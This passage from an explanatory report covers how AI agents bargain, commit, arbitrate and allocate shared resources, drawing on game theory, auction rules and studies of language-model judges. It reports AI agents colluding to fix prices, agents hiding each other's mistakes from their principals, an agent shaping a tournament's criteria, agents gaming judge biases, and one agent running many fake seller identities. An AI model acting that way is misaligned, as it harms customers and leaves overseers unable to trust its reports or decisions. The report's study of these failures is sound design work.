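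Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build prosocial agents, which give weight to the group's total payoff as well as their own. In the disk example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so an agent that weights the total at least as heavily as its own payoff will cooperate. The near-perfect results in the bottom row are weak evidence for this remedy, because agents told to maximise the group's total no longer have a conflict of interest. The middle row is more encouraging, since agents without that instruction usually kept even unenforced agreements. But selfish agents can exploit a prosocial one, and its principal may not want it to give up money for strangers.

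Agents can also write bad contracts when good ones are possible. In a simulation of a shared fishing pond, models often set catch limits far too low. They renegotiated an inefficient contract in only 12.2% of the rounds in which one was in force.

### Commitment by readable code

Programs may be able to make binding agreements without an outside enforcer, because each can read the other's code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the strategies are such programs.

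Tennenholtz's simplest program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets 2. If only B submits it, it defects and A gets at most 1. Both agents therefore cooperate in a game played only once, without fines or reputations. But the program would also defect against a copy with one extra space in its code.

A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when two such programs meet. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that they cooperate if the search is long enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other that depends on a proof about itself. If a short proof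 of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, proving that conditional statement is enough to guarantee that such a proof exists. The program can't be exploited, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

Real agents rarely meet the conditions for this. Each would have to see the other's complete program, understand it and know that it is the one running. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove much about what they will produce. Companies also have reasons to keep these numbers secret. An agent may be able to question another agent or learn which company made it, but a defector could give the same answers as a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma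 experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation.

Agents could write short programs to act for them, which would avoid exposing their models. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit such programs and found that populations of models moved towards approximate program equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extends the approach to a foraging task, with a language model interpreting the other agent's code instead of proving theorems about it. This makes the method more practical, but the interpretation can be wrong. The agents still need a trusted system that runs the submitted programs and stops the models from acting in other ways.

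### When both sides commit first

An agent can also use a commitment to take more for itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can either keep going ("dare") or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version in which each driver loses 9 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

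If A commits irreversibly to daring and B sees this before choosing, B does best by swerving, which gives B 1 and A 5. B could gain the same advantage by committing first, so both have a reason to hurry.

Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B is locking itself in at the same moment. If A commits, it expects 5(1 − *q*) − 9*q*. If A waits, it can swerve when it sees that B has committed, and otherwise both swerve, so it expects *q* + 3(1 − *q*). Committing is better if *q* is below one sixth. If both agents put the chance at 10%, each expects 3.6 from committing and 2.8 from waiting, so both commit and each loses 9.

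Agents that can read each other's code can still fail to agree if they submit their programs simultaneously. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One principal prefers slot 1 and the other slot 2. Each gets 3 from its preferred slot, 1 from the other's, and nothing if they do not meet. If each assistant thinks the other is likely to use a program that gives way to firm demands, both will submit programs that always insist on their own principal's slot, and the meeting will not happen.

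### Threats

A threat is a commitment to harm another agent unless it complies. In the earlier machine-hours example, A had 6 hours worth 36 to it and B had 4 hours worth 40. Suppose A threatens to shut the machine down unless B hands over two of its hours. If B refuses, A would lose its own 36 by carrying out the threat, so B has good reason to doubt it.

The same technology that makes promises credible also makes extortion credible. Suppose A can show B a program that will automatically shut the machine down if B refuses. B would then get 20 by complying and nothing by refusing. B could protect itself by visibly committing never to give in, which would leave A with no reason to make the threat. But if both agents commit before seeing what the other has done, the program shuts the machine down and both get nothing.

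### Safe Pareto improvements

One remedy is for both sides to agree on a fair outcome before anyone commits. In chicken, they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average payoff of 3. But an agent that thinks the other will back down expects a payoff of 5 and will refuse. An agent may also pretend to expect 5 to get a better deal.

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) proposed a way to avoid this disagreement. Principals change their agents' instructions so that every possible result is at least as good for both sides as under the original instructions, and at least one result is better. They don't need to agree on who would have won. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

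Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply the idea to chicken, with one extra option for B. If B concedes, A gets 8 and B gets 0. B would never choose this on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces a total of 8, compared with at most 6 otherwise, so both can gain if A pays B afterwards. The agents first write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and reveal their choices together. They then act on a binding agreement:

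| Written choices (A, B) | Original payoffs | What the agents do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | B concedes and A pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | B concedes and A pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | B concedes and A pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves every difference in payoff between daring and swerving, so the agents have the same reasons to dare as before and should make the same choices. Removing the crash entirely would not be safe in this sense. If both got 3 whenever both dared, each would do better by daring, and an agent that had expected to get 5 would lose by agreeing to the change.

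The main objection is that there are usually many safe improvements, and the agents have to choose one. In this example, another agreement could add 2 to all of A's payoffs and nothing to B's, while a third could do the reverse. A and B would then be in conflict over which agreement to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments makes improvements available in more games but also makes it harder to agree on one. If the agents can't agree, they play the original game and risk the crash again.

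DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program starts with its usual demand. If the demands clash, it checks whether both programs accept the same fallback and, if so, uses it. In the meeting example, the fallback could be slot 3, which is worth 1 to each principal. An assistant gains nothing by provoking a clash to reach slot 3, because giving way would also have earned it 1. If the fallback were worth 2 to each, an assistant would do better to insist on its own slot than to give way. Under certain assumptions, including that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to renegotiate, each player does at least as well by accepting this kind of fallback as by refusing it. With slot 3 as the fallback, the meeting still takes place after a clash, but the principals' total is 2 instead of the 4 they would get from slot 1 or slot 2.

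These schemes also depend on commitments that the other side can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) examines versions that need checking only after the game, which would be easier to arrange than reading an agent's code in advance.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

An agreement can benefit everyone who signs it and still harm others. In one experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale price of 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

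Removing every direct channel did not stop the sellers, because they could still match one another's prices on a public listings board. Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, since competing sellers with the same costs should also settle on the same price. But competition should push that price close to 10, so a regulator would need to check how far the price stays above cost.

Repetition can sustain price-fixing just as it sustains cooperation over the disk. Suppose three sellers share 30 customers, each willing to pay 14. At that price, each seller earns 40 per round, and the customers together pay 120 more than they would at cost. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 120 once, but then starts a price war that leaves it with nothing. It would earn at least as much by keeping the price high if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. With eight sellers,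 the chance must be at least seven eighths, so adding competitors makes collusion harder but does not rule it out.

Operators may also want to stop agents from cooperating when one is supposed to check another's work. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means hiding mistakes from their principals. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control how much these agents can learn about each other, because the transparency that helps agents keep useful agreements also helps them collude.

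## Arbitration and mediation by a third party

A and B's contract over the disk needs an outsider to collect the fine. An outsider can also help settle the conflict itself, and what it needs to know depends on its powers.

| Third party | What it may do | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Impose a settlement | Enough about the agents' values to tell a good settlement from a bad one |
| Proposing mediator | Suggest settlements that the agents may refuse | At least the agents' current offers |
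| Delegated mediator | Act for the agents that delegate, following a published plan | Which agents have delegated |

An arbiter needs the most information because the agents can't refuse a bad decision. A delegated mediator needs little information once it is running, but whoever writes its plan must know roughly what each outcome is worth to the agents.

A mediator that proposes settlements can work from the agents' offers alone. The averaging program that Poudel and colleagues built for the power grid weights each agent's request after the first round. The weight is the distance between the agent's first request and the last average, divided by the distance between its current request and that average. Suppose A asks for 8 machine-hours and B's request would leave A with 3, so the average gives A 5.5. If A lowers its request to 7 and B doesn't move, a plain average would fall to 5, so A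 would lose by conceding. With the weights, A counts 2.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 times as much as B, and the average stays at 5.5. But the weights don't stop A from exaggerating at the start. If A had opened with 10, the average would have started at 6.5 and stayed there.

### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, each party states its position and the arbiter may choose any outcome. In final-offer arbitration, each party submits one offer and the arbiter must pick one of them unchanged. Major League Baseball uses final offers for salary disputes, as Kong, Silveira and Tang note in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*. Supporters of this rule expect it to bring the parties' offers closer together, because an unreasonable offer will probably lose.

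Game theory predicts that the parties will stop well short of meeting. Suppose A and B care only about the average number of machine-hours they get. A's offer would give A *a* hours, and B's offer would give A *b* hours. Neither knows the arbiter's ideal, but both know how likely each value is. Let *F* be the chance that the ideal lies below a given number of hours, and *f* the probability density there. The arbiter picks the offer closer to its ideal, so B's offer wins if the ideal is below the midpoint *m* = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2. On average, A gets

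*a*(1 − *F*(*m*)) + *bF*(*m*).

If A raises its offer slightly, it gains that amount whenever its offer wins, which happens with probability 1 − *F*(*m*). But the midpoint rises by half as much, so A's offer loses some cases it would have won, and each costs A the difference *a* − *b*. A should stop raising its offer when the two effects balance:

1 − *F*(*m*) = (*a* − *b*) × *f*(*m*) ÷ 2.

The same reasoning for B gives

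*F*(*m*) = (*a* − *b*) × *f*(*m*) ÷ 2.

The right-hand sides are equal, so *F*(*m*) must be one half. The midpoint is therefore the median of the arbiter's possible ideals, and *a* − *b* = 1 ÷ *f*(*m*). If the ideal follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the density at its centre is 1 ÷ (*σ*√(2π)), so

*a* − *b* = *σ*√(2π) ≈ 2.5*σ*.

Trainor shows in *Final-Offer Arbitration* that if A and B expect the arbiter to favour 6 hours for A, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, A will offer about 7.25 hours and B about 4.75. An arbiter that thinks 6 is right must then impose an offer about 1.25 hours too high or too low. Publishing past decisions could narrow the gap between the offers by making the arbiter easier to predict.

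Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that the two parties' offers lie at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions of the arbitrator's ideal settlement. But according to a published response, final-offer arbitration is very effective if the arbitrator behaves differently from their model. Armstrong (2004) describes a rule change that Brams and Merrill later proposed, in which the arbitrator picks an offer only if its ideal lies between the two and otherwise imposes that ideal. A party that wants a higher settlement then gains from raising its offer only when the ideal falls between the midpoint of the two offers and its own offer. If the distribution is bell-shaped and centred on the midpoint, this gain is always smaller than the loss from winning less often, so risk-neutral parties keep moving closer until their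 offers meet.

### Evidence from police and fire pay

A different weakness of conventional arbitration is that both sides may hold back concessions if they expect the arbiter to split the difference. The arbiter would then award A half an hour more for each extra hour it demands and half an hour less for each hour it concedes during the talks.

New Jersey offers a way to test this. When police and fire unions could not agree on pay with their towns, state law sent the dispute to final-offer arbitration until 1996 and to conventional arbitration by default after that. Kong and colleagues fitted a model to 586 final-offer cases, then used it to simulate how 119 of the later disputes would have gone under the old rule. Figures are in percentage points of wage increase:

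| | Conventional | Final-offer |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the offers | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation of the awards | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average distance from the ideal award | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The parties exaggerated more under conventional arbitration. Kong and colleagues estimate that the parties' offers gave the arbitrator information only a third as precise as final offers would have, and the data are also consistent with the offers giving no information at all. The awards still came closer to the ideal, because the arbitrator could choose an award between the offers. This comparison depends on the model, since nobody can observe the ideal directly.

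The number of awards barely changed after 1996, so the prospect of a compromise does not seem to have stopped many parties from settling. Arbitrators' awards averaged 0.26 points below the midpoint, so they did not simply split the difference. In Gibbons's *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (1988), the arbitrator learns from the offers under both procedures. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) study parties that pay to inflate their claims before an arbitrator that corrects for the inflation, so the parties can spend money on exaggeration without misleading anyone.

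In simulations, Kong and colleagues found that conventional arbitration tends to do better than final-offer arbitration when the arbitrator already knows a lot about the case. It also tends to do better when everyone knows very little, because the final offers are then far apart. Final-offer arbitration can do better in between. An operator whose arbitrator can read complete usage logs therefore has little reason to restrict it to choosing one of the agents' offers.

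Unions won 63% of the final-offer cases, and the belief that the procedure favoured them helped bring about the reform. But Ashenfelter and Bloom, in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, found that the arbitrators were impartial and the unions were more averse to risk than the employers. A cautious union asks for less, so the arbitrator picks its offer more often. In Kong and colleagues' simulation, a cautious union received an average rise of 7.57%, slightly more than the 7.36% for a union indifferent to risk. It would still have accepted a guaranteed 6.56% to avoid the risk. An agent that wins most of its cases may likewise be making modest demands, so its win rate is poor evidence that the arbiter favours it.

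### How agents exploit a trusting arbiter

A trusting arbiter accepts the values that agents report, chooses the division with the highest total value on those reports and charges the agents nothing. As the running example showed, B could take all ten machine-hours under this rule by exaggerating, and A can do the same.

If A reports 11 per hour instead of 6, the arbiter gives it all 10 hours, because B's most valuable hours are worth only 10 each. A then gets 60 instead of 36, B gets nothing instead of 40, and the true total falls from 76 to 60. B can respond by reporting 12 per hour, which gets it 52 if A stays at 11. Once each agent expects the other to exaggerate, the arbiter can no longer use their reports to find the best division.

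This lie would not work on an arbiter that used Nash's solution, because multiplying all of A's values by the same number does not change the result. But A could instead falsely claim to have the rented machine worth 32 that raised its share to about 7.7 hours in the earlier example.

The arbiter could demand evidence, such as a rental quote, or charge agents for what they receive in a way that makes honesty their best strategy, as some auctions do. Final-offer arbitration would penalise extreme demands, but an arbiter that believed A's false values would still pick the wrong offer.

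### A mediator that acts for agents that delegate

A delegated mediator can work without asking agents about their values. *CoopEval* traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. A navigation app is a rough example, since it can coordinate the routes of drivers who follow it while other drivers choose their own.

In the disk example, suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

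| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting, and if B delegates too, A gets 2 instead of 1. Delegating also always beats cooperating directly. Both agents delegating is therefore an equilibrium, even if they play the game only once. Both defecting is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by delegating alone. Since it doesn't lose anything either, it has no reason to wait for its partner to delegate first.

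According to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz also showed that several classes of mediators can guarantee a strong equilibrium, in which no group of agents can change strategies together so that every member gains. They described another mediator that can't act for the agents but can promise them money. In the game where each agent names the hours it wants, this mediator could ask A to demand 6 and B to demand 4, and promise to compensate either agent if it follows the advice and the other doesn't. Following the advice is then best whatever the other agent does, so if both believe the promise, both follow the advice and the mediator doesn't have to pay.

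The disk plan punishes an agent that refuses to delegate, but this does not hurt the delegating agent, because defecting was its best action anyway. In other games, punishment hurts the agents that delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes agents booking restaurants. A punishing mediator sends every agent that delegated to the same restaurant as the one that did not, and the crowding hurts them all. A Pareto mediator changes the bookings only in ways that leave no delegating agent worse off, for instance by sending one of them to a restaurant with spare tables.

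A mediator that maximises only the agents' total payoff can lead some agents to reject it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a mediator that sacrificed one agent's payoff for the group, and that agent then preferred to defect.

In *CoopEval*, each language-model agent proposed a mediator, and the agents voted on the proposals and then played with the winning mediator. The paper scored payoffs in four social dilemmas on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average rose from 0.07 without any mechanism to 0.70 with mediation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86, while the much older GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o agents sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". In a simulated population where users kept switching to better-performing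 models, the average rose to 1.00.

Delegation requires control over the agents' actions. If A could delegate and then secretly leave its files on the disk, it would get 3 while B got 0.

### Language models as judges

When a dispute depends on arguments instead of numbers, the arbiter may be a language model. Researchers have mostly tested these models as judges of competing answers to a question, not of conflicts over resources, but the same biases could affect both.

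A judge's verdict can depend on which side it reads first. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models from four families compare pairs of answers, then compare them again in the opposite order. The judges chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of verdicts reversed after the swap. Choosing at random would reverse about half. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. An operator can have the judge read each case in both orders and treat a reversed verdict as a tie, but in this experiment that would have left more than half the cases undecided.

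Judges also favoured their own model family. Awuni and colleagues compared how much support different judges gave the same family's answers, and found that judges from that family gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the others did. Better answers could not explain the difference, because all the judges were assessing the same family's answers. Accounting for how predictable the judges found the text reduced the effect by 61%, so the bias may arise partly because judges prefer predictable text.

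According to *BiasScope* (2026), model judges can also rate identical content differently when it carries a well-known model's name. Hiding the agents' names would help with this, but probably not with a preference for familiar writing. An operator should therefore also choose a judge from a different model family than either agent.

Longer arguments have an advantage too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the bias towards long answers at 10–20%, compared with 5–15% for the order of answers and 10–25% for answers from the judge's own model family. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that handled both images and text were more vulnerable to length than to order. Fake references and elaborate formatting can sway both models and people, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

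An AI judge can choose a confident false argument over a neutral, correct one. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain the correct answer neutrally while another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third copy decided between them. Across five small models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the judge sometimes chose the false argument with high confidence. For most of the models, these confident mistakes were least common when each side had a limit of 90 to 120 words. A word limit may therefore help, although the best length could differ for other judges.

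The honest side in that experiment had no chance to reply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, let two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over scientific and technological claims for three turns each. The table shows how often judges chose the correct side:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
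| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |

In the human experiment, the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic, which helps explain the low starting figure. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant.

Weighted voting by groups of human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. When similar judges on a panel discussed the case, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones.

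Human judges can be manipulated too, so replacing a model judge with a person does not remove the problem. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's case to use jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. On average, this moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the technique, whether or not that side was right.

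A judge can improve on the agents' own decision. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), letting a strong model decide raised accuracy most when the debating agents ran on weaker models. With Phi-4 agents, for example, this method reached 67.2% accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the highest of the methods tried. The gains were smaller on legal questions, on multi-step problems, and with stronger debaters. Some of the benefit probably came from the judge model's existing knowledge. A stronger judge would have less of an advantage in a dispute over machine-hours, because the missing facts are the agents' private valuations of those hours.

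### Amazon's arbiter pattern

Amazon's cloud-computing division publishes a design for an arbiter in its engineering guidance, AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. It works like this:

1. The agents handle routine coordination themselves. When they can't resolve a conflict, one of them sends the arbiter a request.
2. The arbiter applies a policy from a separate store, which operators can update without redeploying the arbiter.
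3. It uses an order of priority for contested resources, confidence scores for conflicting decisions, and instructions for undoing an action that has broken a constraint.
4. It sends its decision to the agents, or passes the conflict to a person if it can't resolve it.

AWS warns against sending every interaction through the arbiter, because it would become a bottleneck. Operators should also track how often conflicts occur, how long decisions take and which agents clash most. If the same two agents keep asking for arbitration, changing how they coordinate may be better than settling each dispute separately.

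This design suits a company that owns all the agents. If the agents belonged to different companies, one could easily exploit the confidence scores and win by claiming to be certain. An arbiter that acts only on request will also miss conflicts that no agent notices, such as when a power-saving feature cancels out an antenna adjustment. And an agent that benefits from a conflict has no reason to report it, so operators would need another way to start a case.

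### Appointment, appeals and criteria

B has good reason to distrust an arbiter chosen by A's principal. New Jersey gave both sides a say in choosing the arbitrator. The state commission drew seven names at random from a panel of about 60 arbitrators, and each side struck out up to three and ranked the rest. The arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case. Kong and colleagues think this procedure helps explain why earlier studies found the arbitrators impartial, because it favours people whom both sides like.

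Agents could choose among judge models in the same way, and B could strike out any model from A's family. But a company with thousands of disputes would learn more about the candidates than a person with one. An agent with access to the judge model can also practise on a copy before the hearing until it finds the words that win, whereas a human party can't rerun a hearing it has lost. Liu and colleagues prepared their debates in a similar way, regenerating a manipulated argument until it swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way.

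Training can have the same effect unintentionally. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained to score well with a judge may learn to exploit its biases instead of giving better answers. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

Appeals can correct some errors. Rerunning the same judge on the same text will show whether somebody altered the result, but it may repeat a bias, so an appeal should go to a different model or a person and present the two sides in the opposite order. However, easy appeals give the loser another chance even when the first decision was sound. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the choice of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. If appeals overturned decisions that often, an agent with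 24 at stake would gain about 4.4 on average by appealing, so it would always appeal unless appealing cost more than that. An operator could charge a fee that it refunds if the appeal succeeds, or allow appeals only on stated grounds, such as evidence that the arbiter overlooked.

Agents can also try to influence the criteria, as the Rust agent did when it helped design the tournament in Anthropic's turf war. This is harder if the criteria are fixed before a dispute arises, because no agent yet knows which rule will favour it. But if the criteria are published, agents can misreport their jobs to meet them. For example, if the arbiter gives priority to urgent jobs, agents will label more jobs urgent. Keeping the criteria secret would make such misreporting harder, but the losing agent could not check whether the arbiter had followed them.

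Criteria work better when they depend on facts that the parties can't easily change. The criteria in New Jersey's law included the cost of living and the pay of comparable workers. In Kong and colleagues' data, awards were about a quarter of a percentage point higher for each extra percentage point that arbitrators had recently awarded elsewhere in the same county. In a dispute over machine-hours, an arbiter could use the deadline in a customer's contract or the logged running times of similar jobs. An agent might still split one large job into several small ones to get better treatment, so the operator should count hours by principal rather than by job.

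## Auctions and pricing rules for contested resources

An arbiter has to judge whether B's job is really urgent, but an operator can avoid that judgement by using a pricing rule. The operator publishes a formula that turns the agents' reports into an allocation and a set of charges, and then applies it. With the right charges, an agent gains nothing by exaggerating, so the operator does not have to check the reports.

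The simplest example is the second-price auction. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one machine-hour is worth 10 to B, and A bids 6. B pays 6 whether it bids 7, 10 or 20, so bidding less than 10 can't lower the price and may lose B the hour. Bidding more than 10 changes the outcome only if A also bids above 10, and then B would pay more than the hour is worth to it. B therefore does best to bid exactly what the hour is worth to it, whatever A does.

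### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, named after three economists, extends this idea to many items and agents:

1. Each agent reports what every possible share would be worth to it.
2. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. The operator charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others. This is the most the others could have had without that agent, minus what they get now.

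With honest reports, the ten machine-hours go like this:

| Agent | Hours | Value to the agent | Other agent's value if this one stayed away | Other agent's value now | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 36 | 52 | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| B | 4 | 40 | 60 | 36 | 24 | 16 |

The lie that worked on a trusting arbiter leaves the liar worse off here. If A reports 11 per hour, it gets all ten hours but pays 52 for them, so it gains only 8 instead of 24. If B claims that every hour is worth 10, it pays 60 for time that is worth 52 to it, so it loses 8.

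A's net gain is its own value minus its payment, or

*v*<sub>A</sub> − (52 − *v*<sub>B</sub>) = (*v*<sub>A</sub> + *v*<sub>B</sub>) − 52,

where *v*<sub>B</sub> is the value B reports for its share. A can't change the 52, because it depends only on B's report. A therefore does best when the sum in brackets is as high as possible, and the operator maximises exactly that sum if A tells the truth.

### Where the money goes

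The agents pay 36 in total, and the operator cannot return this money to them without rewarding false reports. If it returned half to each agent, A could gain by reporting 9 per hour instead of its true value of 6. The allocation would not change, because 9 still lies between B's two values of 10 and 2, but B's payment would rise from 24 to 36. A's refund would then rise from 18 to 24, a gain of 6. With more agents, the operator can sometimes return part of the money safely by making each agent's refund depend only on the others' reports.

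If one company owns the machine and both agents, the payments only move money between its own accounts. Agents with separate principals may object, because a free equal split would leave them with 30 and 42, more than the 24 and 16 they keep under VCG. VCG raises the total value from 72 to 76, but the operator collects 36 of that in payments.

When one agent already owns the resource, the pricing rule can pay out more than it collects, because by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, honest and efficient trade may need an outside subsidy.

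### Bundles and collusion

Identical machine-hours are easy to allocate. If the items differ and agents want particular combinations, each agent may need to report a value for every bundle. Ten items make 1,023 bundles, and thirty make more than a billion. Finding the best allocation is then NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. To calculate the payments, the operator also has to solve the problem again for each agent, with that agent left out. A faster method that finds a good but not necessarily the best allocation can remove agents' incentive to report their values honestly.

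VCG also does not prevent agents from colluding to misreport their values. Suppose A reports 1 per hour and B reports that its later hours are worthless. A still gets 6 hours and B still gets 4, but their payments fall from 36 to 4. Neither would gain by reporting honestly instead, so unlike price-fixing among sellers, the arrangement does not need enforcing.

### False-name bids

An agent can also collude with itself by bidding under several names. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2006), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, credit this observation to 1999 work by Sakurai and colleagues and give a two-item example. Suppose the items are machines. Agent C has a job worth 5 that needs both, and the pair is worth 8 to agent D. If D bids honestly, it wins and pays 5.

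If D instead poses as two agents that each bid 4 for one machine, they win with a total of 8. If either false agent were absent, C would win with 5. Each false agent is therefore charged C's 5 minus the other false agent's 4, which is 1, so D pays 2 in total instead of 5.

D pays even less if the false bids are higher. If each false agent bids 5, each is charged 5 − 5 = 0, and D gets both machines free. This works even if the pair is worth only 1 to D, in which case the total value falls from 5 to 1.

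Lehmann and colleagues proved that false names can't help a bidder if the other bidders' combined valuation has diminishing returns, so that each additional item is worth no more than the last. B's valuation of machine-hours has this property, so A gains nothing by posing as two agents. C's valuation doesn't, because one machine alone is worth nothing to C and adding a second is worth 5. False names are therefore less of a risk for operators that sell interchangeable hours than for those that sell bundles.

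*False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stronger attack, in which some of the false bidders withdraw after the operator has announced the results. Suppose D needs only the first machine, which it values at 3. It bids 3 for that machine and 5 for the other under a false name. Both bids win, the true one at a price of 0 and the false one at a price of 2. D then withdraws the false bid to avoid paying the 2. A deposit that bidders forfeit if they withdraw would make this attack less attractive.

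An agent can start a hundred copies of itself in seconds, while a person needs some effort to maintain several convincing accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) includes a related fraud in which one deceptive agent runs many seller identities. An operator could require each bid to come from a verified principal and treat all bids from the same principal as one. This would make the attack harder but would not stop a principal that can set up new companies.

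### Rules that work without money

Many agents have no money to spend, or have principals who do not want them to spend it, which makes honest reporting much harder to secure. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite studied rules that choose one outcome based on the agents' rankings. They proved that if there are three or more outcomes, any of them can win, and agents may rank them in any order, then honesty is always best for every agent only if one agent is a dictator whose first choice always wins.

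Suppose five agents vote on a language for a shared backend. Two want Rust, two want Go, and the fifth prefers TypeScript, then Go, then Rust. If the fifth votes honestly, Rust and Go tie, but if it votes for Go, Go wins, so it gains by misreporting its first choice. The theorem implies that no voting rule can prevent every such case without making one agent a dictator.

VCG avoids the theorem by restricting how agents may rank outcomes. It assumes that each agent prefers more money to less and values money the same way whatever the outcome. A rule without money must restrict agents' preferences in some other way to avoid the theorem.

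*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) assumes that each agent runs copies of a task that needs resources in fixed proportions, and that it wants to run as many copies as it can. This restriction suits computing jobs. An agent's dominant resource is the one for which its share of the total supply is largest. The rule increases every agent's share of its dominant resource at the same rate until a resource that they need runs out.

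Suppose A and B share 12 processors and 48 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 8 GB, which is a sixth of the memory. Each of B's needs 2 processors and 2 GB, which is a sixth of the processors. The rule therefore gives them the same number of tasks, and the processors run out at four each:

| | Processors | Memory | Tasks | Tasks under an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 32 GB | 4 | 3 |
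| B | 8 | 8 GB | 4 | 3 |

Ghodsi and colleagues showed that no agent does worse under this rule than with an equal split of every resource, and that no agent can get more by lying about its requirements. For example, if A claimed to need 2 processors per task, the processors would run out once each agent had three tasks. A would run one task fewer and have three idle processors.

The rule ignores how much each task is worth. It splits a single resource equally, which falls short of the best total in the machine-hours example. It also doesn't protect against false names, since an agent with two identities receives two shares.

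### When a market can match a central planner

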